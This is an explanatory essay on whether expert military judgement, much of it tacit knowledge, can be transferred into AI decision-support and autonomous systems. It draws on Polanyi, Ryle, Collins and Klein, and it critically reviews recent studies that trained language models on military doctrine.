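# Transferring human expert judgement into autonomous military decision systems

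## What military experts know and how much of it is written down

Armed forces are building AI systems meant to plan, advise or act as an experienced officer would. Models for these systems learn patterns largely from text, including manuals, course notes, risk forms and accounts of past decisions. Experienced officers read the same texts, but they also spent years on exercises and deployments, making mistakes alongside people who knew more. Their expert judgement, the ability to decide well where rules give no single answer, rests partly on tacit knowledge, which is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. How much of this knowledge a machine could acquire depends on what kind of knowledge it is and on what the writers of the documents were trying to record.

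### Systems that advise and systems that act

A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the choice to a person. An autonomous decision system chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving that action.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers gradually built more specialist knowledge into intricate decision trees. Developers now mostly train such systems on data. Wood and colleagues describe what the systems do using the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making developed by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Software sorts raw intelligence to help people observe and orient, and it can help them decide by generating and ranking several courses of action (candidate plans).

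Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends little on how sophisticated its software is. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, gives the example of Phalanx and Goalkeeper, naval guns from the 1970s that defend a ship against incoming threats. They contain no AI, but once a crew switches one on, it searches for, tracks and fires at whatever matches a preset profile. It therefore fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. NATO's definition of autonomy appears more demanding, because it describes a system working from "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". The same machine can also count as autonomous or not depending on the procedure for using it. Anduril, a US arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission by itself,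 but according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an operator reportedly still has to approve each attack, a requirement that a commander could remove.

NATO's Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, shows where decision support stands in late 2026. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that Allied Command Operations, the alliance's operational headquarters, would start using it within 30 days, and that American commands around the world already relied on it heavily. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) dates full technical operational capability to 22 June 2026. Forces News' November article *Melting the frozen middle* mentions only an "initial" capability this year,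 but NATO's own statement is more authoritative. NATO has separately cleared the system for its classified network. More than 10,000 people use it, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

Maven is more a platform than a model. It connects command systems that previously did not share data, and it accepts AI models from different firms, including the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Officers build their own applications on it. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that they built more than 50 during 2025. In a large exercise this spring, Maven automated the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses. An exercise staff would normally want somebody experienced to invent a plausible enemy.

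NATO presents all this as help for a headquarters, but Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, chief of AI in the Maven task force, described less human involvement than a staff officer reading a ranked list would have. Lubecke told AFCEA that machines must communicate directly with other machines and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star command, with a first working capability by 1 October 2027. US weapons policy requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this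 phrase has lacked a clear definition.

### What the documents record, and for whom

Doctrine is an armed force's official written guidance on how to operate. The US defence dictionary defines it as the fundamental principles by which forces guide their actions, and calls it "authoritative but requires judgment in application" (quoted in DAML, 2001). The Company Leader's *A Beginner’s Guide to Army Doctrine* (2020) distinguishes it from other US Army publications. Regulations set limits on administrative matters, training publications cover specific tasks, and technical manuals give specifications and maintenance instructions. Doctrine is more general and is written for people already in the profession. In Britain, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre's *Army doctrine primer*, since withdrawn, describes doctrine as a set of principles "held and taught" and the source of the professional's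 body of knowledge. The Centre wrote the primer partly to change the army's attitude to doctrine, which suggests that many officers had made little use of it.

Doctrine writers know that written doctrine has limits. In 2025, the US Army published a new manual on what it means to be a soldier. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, explained in the foreword that the manual conveys values through stories and in non-prescriptive terms, and he added that applying it requires judgement (Stenson, 2025, *Army publishes doctrinal primer on the profession of arms*).

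A training curriculum consists of the lessons, exercises and standards by which a force teaches and grades its people. In the US Army, the basic unit is a task, with the conditions under which the student performs it and the standard the student has to reach. An evaluator marks each step on a list as done or not done. This format records what an instructor can see and grade, and it relies on an instructor being there. Instructors do much of the teaching by adding demonstrations, stories about patrols that went wrong, or remarks afterwards, such as that the student gave the right order ten seconds late, and few of those remarks are written down.

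A risk assessment records an operation's hazards, their likelihood and severity, the measures taken against them, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. A junior officer often writes it before the operation for the commander who has to sign it. The officer has a fair idea of what the commander expects to see, and reads the risk level off a standard grid called the risk matrix. The form therefore tends to contain hazards the organisation already recognises, described as they appeared before the operation.

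All these documents were written for trained people, so they leave out what such readers already know. No manual for officers explains what a frightened driver looks like, for example, which is sensible as long as the reader is an officer.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its name and summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." In his first example, a person can recognize a familiar face among a thousand, or even a million, but usually cannot say how. He acknowledged that witnesses could communicate this knowledge with the right equipment, since police had them assemble a likeness from a large collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features. But a witness still cannot say how they match a pictured nose to the one they remember. Polanyi argued that we attend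 *from* the features *to* the face, relying on the features without focusing on them, and so we cannot report them.

His other well-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and the turn pushes the bicycle upright again. For a small angle of lean θ (in radians) at speed v, the path must have a curvature of about gθ/v², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so doubling the speed reduces the required curvature to a quarter. Practically no cyclist knows this rule. It can be written down in full, but memorising it would not keep a learner upright, because nobody can work it out quickly enough while also steering.

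In a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. He rejected the view that knowing how is always a form of knowing that, so that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult and apply rules well or badly, he argued. If doing it well required a further rule about how to apply rules, that rule would require another, and nobody would ever act. At some point a person must be able to act well without consulting a rule. Ryle imagined a weak chess player who memorises every rule and maxim a strong player can think of to tell him, and still plays stupidly.

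The dictionary entry for doctrine includes the words "requires judgment in application". A second manual on when to apply the first would not remove that requirement, because officers would need judgement to apply the second manual too.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed Ryle's argument in 2001. They argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of a certain way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. They also pointed out that people often act on what they know without consulting it first, in which case the regress never starts. They may well be right about what knowledge is, but their account doesn't help the writer of a manual much, because a person may be able to show that way of riding only by doing it.

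Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, gives the most useful account of tacit knowledge for asking what somebody could record. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argued that people had been using the word "tacit" for three different things.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, and is tacit only because of the relations between people. It may be secret, the expert may not realise that the learner lacks it, or the expert may never have noticed it. Collins saw this in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from the published papers alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. One electrical lead had to be short, but some of the people with working lasers had short leads without knowing that the length mattered. Once somebody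 noticed this, anyone could write it down.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Collins points out that if bicycles fell over much more slowly, people could ride by following a formula for balancing. A machine with fast enough sensors and motors can already follow it. This kind of knowledge can therefore be recorded as measurements, which will usually help a machine more than a human student.

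*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person gets it by living in that community. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes collective knowledge as well as the somatic knowledge of how to balance, because the rider needs a sense of what other road users in that town expect and will tolerate. Schraagen describes the same kind of knowledge in drivers, though he does not use Collins's terms. When a cyclist comes fast from the left and avoids eye contact, the driver waits despite having the right of way. If the cyclist looks up and slows down, the driver edges forward or waves the cyclist through. In the "Pittsburgh left", which is against the rules but keeps traffic moving, a driver turns across the oncoming lane just as the light goes green, provided that the driver opposite is willing to allow it.

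Collins thought that nobody had any idea how to build a machine with collective tacit knowledge, short of somehow making it a member of society. That claim looks weaker than it did in 2010. Schraagen judged such coordination to be far beyond self-driving cars, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic in several cities. Language models have been trained on an enormous amount of what communities write to and about each other, though it is still disputed whether this amounts to the immersion Collins had in mind or only to a written record of it. The three kinds of tacit knowledge still differ in the work needed to capture them. Relational knowledge requires asking the right question, and somatic knowledge requires installing the right sensor. Even a good record of collective knowledge goes out of date, because the community keeps changing its habits.

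### How experienced commanders decide

All this might matter little in practice if experts made their important decisions by explicit reasoning that they could write down. The standard planning process in Western armies is based on a similar assumption. A staff develops several courses of action, compares them against criteria and recommends one. In the mid-1980s the US Army paid the psychologist Gary Klein to find out how people decide when they have no time for this process. He and his colleagues chose to study fire commanders because these commanders make life-and-death decisions often enough for researchers to examine.

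Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about their hardest recent incidents. They divided each incident into decision points, the moments when the commander could have acted differently. The commanders mostly had not compared options, although Klein had expected that under pressure they would compare just two, a favourite and a rival. Some objected that they never made decisions at all. About four in five of the 156 decision points fitted a different pattern, which Klein called recognition-primed decision.

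The commander sees the situation as an instance of a familiar type. Recognising the type gives the commander four things: the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next, realistic goals, and a typical action. If events go against the expectation, the commander concludes that the situation is of some other type and reassesses it, perhaps trying out a story that would explain the odd facts. If events fit the expectation, the commander chooses the typical action and, given a few seconds, imagines carrying it out in this building with this crew. If the imagined action works, the commander carries it out. If it doesn't, the commander alters it, and moves on to another action only if no alteration would make it work. The commander therefore takes the first action that will work, without comparing it with others to find the best.

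Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) has a good example of someone imagining a plan before acting on it. A woman had fallen or jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging across the metal supports of a sign. The lieutenant in charge first considered a rescue harness. He pictured his crew trying to get it onto her from behind and then from the front, saw that either way they would have to move her dangerously, and rejected it. He rejected another strap for similar reasons. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves. He pictured lifting her an inch or two, sliding the belt under her and buckling it, found no problem, and gave the order. He had not foreseen that the belt, made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, would be too loose on a thin woman. She slid out of it, and the crew on the ladder below caught her.

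Another lieutenant took his men into a house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was oddly quiet and hotter than a small fire could explain. He ordered everybody out. Shortly afterwards the floor collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he had not known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, and mentioned the heat and the quiet only when interviewers took him back through the event. In Collins's terms, much of what he knew was relational, meaning that he could state it once somebody asked in the right way. Knowledge elicitation, the structured interviewing or observation of experts, is meant to draw out such knowledge.

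Klein's team and others later found the same pattern among tank platoon leaders and naval officers, and the US Marine Corps included intuitive decision-making alongside analytical decision-making in its 1996 manual on command and control. A weakness of this evidence is that it consists largely of people's later recollections of thoughts that, according to the theory, they were barely aware of having. Interviewers who look for cues will also be told about some, whether or not those cues guided the decision. A chess study by Klein and colleagues in the 1990s provides firmer evidence because the researchers could check the quality of the moves. The first move that occurred to a player was usually good, and much better than chance.

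In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for cataloguing errors of intuition, examined when people should trust such recognition. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the surroundings are regular enough to contain real cues and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is not evidence for or against it. House fires meet both conditions fairly well, but wars meet them less well, and commanders at higher levels have fewer chances to practise.

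### A car at a checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a lieutenant's platoon has run a vehicle checkpoint outside a market town for five months. Late one afternoon, a white saloon comes over the rise faster than the cars before it.

Doctrine and her headquarters' rules of engagement allow a commander to use force against a hostile act or clear hostile intent. The force must be necessary and proportionate, and her soldiers must warn first if there is time. The doctrine and rules don't describe what hostile intent looks like from a distance, in a particular town, through a dusty windscreen.

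Her course taught her how to lay out a checkpoint, what order to give warnings in, and how to report. She practised with role-players while an evaluator ticked off the steps. Like every student, she knew the instructors would send a car only if something was going to happen.

She filled in the risk form herself. It lists an attack by vehicle (unlikely, catastrophic) and civilians who misunderstand signals (occasional, critical). The measures are barriers, lighting, signs in the local language and an interpreter. Her battalion commander accepted the remaining risk as medium and signed.

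She notices different things. The sun is low behind the checkpoint, so for the next twenty minutes nobody driving towards it can read the sign. The car is fast, but it sways and dips the way a full family car does on that stretch. The driver flashes his headlights, which is a courtesy in this district. The man at the tea stall, who was indoors with the shutter down on both days when there was trouble, is still pouring tea. Her machine-gunner, who talks all day, has stopped talking.

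She thinks the car is carrying a family in a hurry with the sun in their eyes, so she expects the driver to brake for the broken tarmac, as local people do. The next step in the warning sequence is a flare. She imagines the driver, half blind, taking it for an attack and accelerating, and the gunner firing. Instead, she speaks quietly to the gunner and sends the interpreter forward, into the shade of the barrier, to give the palm-down wave that people here use for "slow". If the car doesn't brake at the broken tarmac, she is wrong about it and still has a moment to act.

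| What she notices | Kind of tacit knowledge | What it would take to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cannot read the sign at this hour | Relational | One line in the handover notes, if anybody thought of it |
| The car moves like a loaded family car | Somatic | A camera and a large number of recorded approaches |
| The headlights are a courtesy, and the tea seller expects no trouble | Collective | Long acquaintance with the town, kept up as its habits change |
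| The gunner's silence means that he is frightened | Mostly relational | She could write it down, but would hardly put it on a form her commander reads |

The sorting is rough. Anyone could add "flashing headlights are polite here" to a briefing, but it would be harder to add when this stops being true, for instance after attackers have learned that soldiers relax when they see flashing headlights.

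Her experience does not make her judgement right. In five months she has seen thousands of harmless cars and no attacks, so on Kahneman and Klein's conditions she has had excellent practice at recognising harmless drivers, such as a family in a hurry, but no practice at recognising a bomber. A more nervous lieutenant who relied on the risk form and the warning sequence would do better on the day of an attack.

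On this day the car brakes at the broken tarmac. Her soldiers look inside, find a grandmother and a lot of shopping, and wave the car through. The log entry contains the time, the number plate and the words "stopped, searched, released".

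## The case for training systems on doctrine and course material

The lieutenant at the checkpoint had studied the rules on warnings and hostile intent from books, and answered an instructor's questions about them, before she ever stood on a road with a weapon. People who want to train AI systems on doctrine and course material argue that if written material is a good enough start for officers, it should be a good enough start for a machine too, since a machine can get through far more of it.

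Doctrine is also better training material than its dry style suggests. A sentence advising commanders to keep a reserve is short because it summarizes what generations of commanders learned by fighting without one. A reader can learn the lesson without suffering the same casualties. The sentence leaves out the cases behind it, but the fact that armies run schools suggests that such conclusions are useful without them.

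A model can be trained on far more text than any captain could read, including eight thousand official publications and all the memoirs, inquiries and campaign histories. These texts overlap, and one author spells out for a different reader what another leaves out as too obvious. Much of what Collins called relational tacit knowledge is therefore probably in print somewhere. A model may also pick up regularities that no single text states. For example, if no manual gives the usual delay in a river crossing, but several hundred accounts mention both the planned and actual times, a model that becomes good at predicting such accounts will have learned the usual delay.

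The best support for this idea comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without the rules or any description of a board. The moves it predicted were almost always legal. Training had also produced something inside the network that worked like a board. The researchers could read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to match a different position, the predictions changed to suit it.

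However, a list of Othello moves fully determines the board position, while military writing leaves out most of what happened. If nobody writes down that the gunner had stopped talking, collecting more text will not recover that detail. How far the argument applies to military writing depends on how much of an officer's knowledge leaves some trace in print, and building a model is one way to find out.

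### How a model learns from manuals

Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, give the fullest public account of the process from manuals to a finished model. They work at two South Korean universities and at the arms company Hanwha Systems, which provided 96% of the funding. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about eight billion parameters.

A "base" model has only been pretrained. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, though it may respond to a question with more questions.

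The first stage of SALUTE continues this process on military text. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public documents from the US Army, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Department of War. They split the documents into passages and removed contents pages and near-duplicates. A larger language model scored 15,000 passages for military usefulness and text quality, and a small model trained to imitate those scores rated the rest. They discarded the lowest-scoring 15%, which left about 107 million tokens. A model trained after they discarded 30% did worse than one trained with no filtering, so some of the low-scoring text must have been useful.

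The second stage is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The examples here were about 255,000 questions with answers, written by a language model, Qwen3-30B, rather than by officers. Qwen3-30B sorted passages by type, wrote questions about each one, and then answered them with the passage included in its input. The doctrine questions cover what a concept means, what a role is for, how a process runs, or under what conditions a rule applies. One is about when an Army airfield may serve as a bad-weather alternate for foreign aircraft, and its answer covers who has to authorise this and what they must coordinate first.

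Two features of these examples matter for expert judgement. Nearly two thirds of them, 163,600, come from a decade of official defence news rather than doctrine. The instructions for writing doctrine questions also ruled out hypothetical scenarios. That was sensible, since nothing in the passage could confirm the answer to one, but instructors normally test students' judgement by asking what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

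The third stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. SALUTE has about 19,000 military pairs. The better answer comes from the fine-tuning set, and Qwen3-30B wrote the worse one on instructions to make it fluent but incomplete, too general, poorly supported or confused. Training lowers this quantity for each pair:

−log σ( β [ log(g/g₀) − log(b/b₀) ] )

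Here g and b are the probabilities that the model now gives to the good and the bad answer, and g₀ and b₀ are the probabilities it gave them before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The quantity falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. The formula does not include the reason one answer is better, so what the model learns depends entirely on how the two answers in each pair differ.

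At every stage the team also mixed in general material, because a model trained on one subject tends to get worse at others. When they fine-tuned on the military questions alone, the model averaged 56.0 on general tests, compared with 61.7 when they used the mixture.

In retrieval, software looks up passages in a document store and gives them to an unchanged model along with the question. The model is then like the chess player Ryle imagined, who has all the maxims to hand but must still apply them. Training changes how the model responds, which is closer to forming a habit, so people who accept Ryle's argument have some reason to prefer training.

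### What the scores measure

Park and colleagues tested the model after each stage and compared it with others. A second language model marked the open questions.

| Model | Multiple choice (% correct) | Open questions (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 85.1 | 63.5 |
| After preference training | 86.0 | 64.5 |
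| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own finished version | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 80.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, a larger model | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, with no added defence training | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The 14-point gain in multiple choice is real but overstates what the military text contributed, because the starting model had never learned to answer questions properly. The gain is about nine points over Alibaba's finished version, which had learned to do so. The raw manuals seem to have added little. When the team skipped continued pretraining on the 107 million tokens of doctrine but kept the two later stages, the model still scored 84.6%, about 14 fewer correct answers out of 973. Most of the improvement came with the question-and-answer training. Much the same process produced the test questions, so some of that improvement may be familiarity with the style of question.

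The team kept the passages behind the test questions out of the training material, so the model could not have been reciting them and must have worked from what other passages had in common with them. This is roughly what advocates of the approach predict, although military publications repeat one another so much that the same facts may well have appeared elsewhere in different words. The document store for retrieval lacked those passages too, which made the comparison fair but probably understates how well retrieval would work in practice, because a headquarters would put the relevant manual in the store. When the doctrine changes, replacing a manual there is also easier than retraining a model.

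The test began with 1,200 passages. Qwen3-30B wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options. GPT-5 then rated each multiple-choice question for validity and difficulty, and the team kept the 973 out of 8,139 that scored at least four out of five on both. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 200 of these and 200 of the open questions. All 400 passed, but practitioners could accept a question they had marked as failing one criterion, so a question with a factual error could get through. On individual criteria, 87% to 97% of the practitioners' verdicts were favourable.

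GPT-5 had therefore approved the answer key to a test on which it then scored 92.2%. This is less serious than it sounds, because GPT-5 had the source passage when it checked the key but not when it took the test. Qwen3-30B wrote the questions and still scored only 78.1%. But removing the questions whose answers GPT-5 had rejected probably raised its score somewhat.

Even with some allowance for that, a general model beat one that had gone through three stages of military training. Military text may still matter, because these documents are on public websites and GPT-5 probably saw many of them in pretraining. This suggests that a strong general model has already learned most of what this test measures, and that specialised training mainly helps a small model catch up. With that training, the eight-billion-parameter model scored eight points higher than Qwen3-30B. Specialised training should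 also matter more for documents that general models have never seen, such as classified plans or a school's internal files, but SALUTE used only public material and so did not test this.

GPT-5 is also no longer a strong model. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on military planning. The models satisfied 58% of the requirements stated outright in a document, but only 33% of those that called for an inferred judgement.

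Park and colleagues interpret their results as more than recall. One question asks why an artillery unit might delay surveying reference points on the ground while satellite positioning is available. Their model chose the correct explanation, that satellite positioning makes the survey less urgent, while two general models of similar size chose a vaguer one. The researchers take this as evidence that their model captured "doctrinal decision logic". It is fair evidence that the model can distinguish a reason from a set of related terms, which officers also need to do. But the reason was in the source document. The question doesn't test whether the model can judge if that reason still holds, as a battery commander who suspects that someone is about to jam the signal would have to do.

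Another example question is about US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint that a "blemish-free record" makes officers avoid risks. SALUTE's model answered well. One general model responded that Hegseth was not the official associated with such views, and another did not answer. The question is about command judgement, but the models differed mostly because SALUTE's had access to more recent news.

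The team release the resources for research and do not intend them for real operations, mission-critical settings or autonomous decision support.

### Claims of expert quality

Others have claimed more, and their claims depend on what they counted as an expert performance.

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) report "military task parity" with GPT-5. They fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million records that language models had generated from military documents and websites. They work at EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for devices with no network connection. The best practical reason for a small specialised model is that it can run on such devices, because the link to a data centre may be the first thing lost in a war.

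The "tasks" are written questions about infantry work, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The reference answers come from official sources, and a language model marks the responses. Across four sets of questions and three settings for how long the models reasoned, EdgeRunner's model won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. Two of the wins came on the largest set, with 5,000 questions, and look fairly solid. The ties are less informative, because a tie means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and small sets can hide large differences. On the 142 cyber questions, the only set that a person wrote without AI help, one comparison counted as a tie even though EdgeRunner's model had an error rate 39% higher than GPT-5's.

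Three Army officers with more than 45 years' experience between them checked that the questions in the other three sets were realistic and the answers correct. No officer took the test, so "parity" is between two models, and the results don't show how either compares with a soldier. The company's researchers describe their aim as "knowledge injection, rather than reasoning improvements". When they added machine-written examples of reasoning to the training data, the results got worse.

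An older experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory does include a comparison with a person. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had GPT-4 models produce courses of action for a battle in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. They did not train the models, and the only doctrine was a few sentences in the prompt naming the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks. Plans gained points when units advanced across a bridge or destroyed an enemy unit, and were penalised for retreats and friendly losses.

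The human expert was one person, who played the scenario 15 times. The best version of the system scored 3.4% below that person on average and lost more of its own units. That is a creditable result given that the person could steer units throughout the battle, while the model gave each unit a single order at the start. But the model's plans improved after people told it which units should take on the enemy aircraft and how to divide the rest, so part of the judgement in the better plans was theirs. Scoring well in this game is also far from planning well for a real brigade, which has to find fuel and allow for a neighbouring unit that is running late.

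In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) use doctrine as the blueprint for a system. They assign suitable software to each step of the planning process, so that a commander could see how the system reached a recommendation. They have not built or tested it, and they leave the final decision to commanders. The difficulty lies in implied tasks, which they define as tasks that commanders identify by their own judgement. For example, a unit ordered to take a hill may first have to secure the road leading there, even if the order doesn't mention the road. Park, Shim and Kim propose that a language model extract such tasks from the text of the order. This would probably work for the hill and the road, since military writing contains many similar cases. It is less likely to work when the task follows from something that whoever wrote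 the order didn't know.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) makes the boldest claim. It reports that 47 senior strategists rated its model's plans at 8.42 out of ten and human experts' plans at 7.89. This result is unreliable. Imanov and colleagues have not released the model or the classified part of its training data. The same 47 strategists apparently annotated the plans used for training, and if so, they may have scored the model highly because its plans resembled their own thinking. The forecasting test used events from 1945 to 2020, a period the training material also covers. The paper is dated January 2026, but its list of versions includes one from the last quarter of that year. It also reports training on 2.048 trillion tokens from a collection of 2 billion, which would mean about a thousand passes over the same text.

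### Graded exercises

Nearly all this work uses manuals and news. A training curriculum also contains students' answers to exercises, together with the instructors' grades, and these are better suited to the purpose. No developer seems to have published a model trained on them, though armed forces may be training such models privately. Imanov and colleagues say they trained on war-college games and reviews of exercises, but this has the same problems as their other claims.

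A doctrine manual gives the principle that a reserve should be able to arrive in time, and marked student plans show how it applies to particular ground. Suppose sixty students at a staff college each write a plan from the same map and order, and between them they put the reserve in twenty different places. On one plan the instructor writes, "Won't reach the bridge before dark." Marked plans like these show which positions are close enough on that ground and which are too far away. They also contain plausible mistakes, which manuals rarely print and which a model needs in order to learn to avoid them.

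Such student plans would suit preference training particularly well. In SALUTE, the worse answer in each pair is worse because a language model left something out or blurred it, so a model trained on these pairs learns to give complete and careful answers. Two student plans might both be complete, careful and consistent with doctrine, yet one would still be better, and that difference would be much closer to what people mean by judgement.

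The nearest public equivalent is the set of 1,257 marking criteria that planning experts wrote for MA-Bench's ten invented crises. Each criterion is one thing a good answer should contain or one mistake it should avoid, weighted by importance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use the criteria only to grade models, but a developer could in principle also train a model on them by rewarding it for each criterion its answer satisfies.

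Grades also have faults. The US Army's checklists, which record only whether each step was done, would add little to the manuals because they leave out comments such as an instructor's remark that the right order came ten seconds late. Experts also grade differently. Four qualified planners who graded a sample for MA-Bench reached an agreement of 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model trained on one instructor's grades would learn that instructor's personal preferences along with the sound advice.

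The lieutenant also noticed a problem on her own course, where a car came to the checkpoint only if something was going to happen. Almost all cars in exercises are like this, so a model trained on exercises would have very few examples of the ordinary traffic she watched for five months, and would probably predict trouble far too often.

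## The case for learning from experts' own decisions

Some people who build these systems would rather start with the decisions of experienced officers than with marked exercises, which are still schoolwork. Klein's fire lieutenant, for example, couldn't at first explain his order to leave the house, but he gave it at a particular moment, in response to heat and quiet that an instrument could have measured. If engineers collected enough such moments, a system might learn what experts do without anyone first putting all of it into words. Ryle's account of skill gives this approach some support, because if know-how lies in performing well, the performance is the natural thing to study.

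Engineers can ask experts about their decisions or watch them being experts, and they have decades of experience with both.

### Asking experts

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide while they work. Leu and Abbass (2018), in *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, trace it to early twentieth-century factory studies that timed the movements of good workers. In most versions, an analyst collects material from experts, interprets it, and puts it into a form others can use, such as a lesson, a diagram or a program.

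Klein's team developed their own version, the critical decision method, while interviewing fire commanders. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes it for the US Army's behavioural research institute. The interviewer first helps the expert pick an incident, usually from the previous three months, in which experience made a difference and a newer person might have failed. The expert tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible. The two then go back over it to build a timeline, usually with a map the expert draws, and mark each point at which the expert's understanding changed or a different action was possible.

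Most of the knowledge comes out when the interviewer and expert return to those points one at a time. The interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they expected to happen next, what they were trying to achieve, what else they could have done and why they didn't. The interviewer may also ask what a less experienced officer would have got wrong, or whether an earlier incident came to mind. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering an earlier fire in which a billboard's supports burned away and it crashed into the street.

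In a study of tank platoon leaders, researchers compared cadets with their instructors. Through an interview, they traced one cadet's poor observation position to a failure to sense what the other tank crews and the enemy could see from where they were. A checklist would have recorded only that the position was poor.

If somebody had interviewed the lieutenant on the evening after she let the white saloon through, she would probably have said first that a car came in fast and they slowed it down. She would have mentioned the low sun, the headlights and the tea seller later, when the interviewer asked why she hadn't fired the flare.

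Some of the best measurements of how much experts leave out when nobody questions them like this come from surgery, because researchers can count the steps in an operation. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared each lesson with a master list of steps compiled with the help of three more surgeons. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. When they described the operation in an interview, they covered 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting. For an operation on the main artery of the thigh, descriptions from structured interviews were about 70% more complete than surgeons' unaided descriptions, according to *The Use of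 Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*.

The percentages are imprecise because they come from three surgeons and a list with only five decisions, and some of the apparent omissions may have been steps the surgeons thought unnecessary. But the experts left out decisions more often than actions, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train a model on lectures. A third of the list was still missing after prompting, so an engineer would have to interview several experts and combine their answers.

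Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, did this for the same airway operation. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, merged the results into one standard description, and had all six correct it. Then they randomly assigned 26 trainees to learn either from this material or from the usual course. When the trainees operated on a model, those taught from the interviews scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others. The test favoured them somewhat, because the marking checklist came from the same interviews and one of the six surgeons taught them. The two groups did about equally well on a written test. The study suggests that learners can use what interviewers learn from experts, though these learners already knew a good deal about neck anatomy.

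### Expert systems and the shortage of rules

Engineers first tried to give machines this kind of knowledge by writing it down as rules. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored if-then rules that a "knowledge engineer" had drawn out of specialists, and a separate program worked out which rules applied to each case. MYCIN, built at Stanford University, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists rated its advice on ten cases of meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford's medical faculty. Rules from experts could reproduce good judgement, at least in a narrow field where much of the evidence came from laboratory results.

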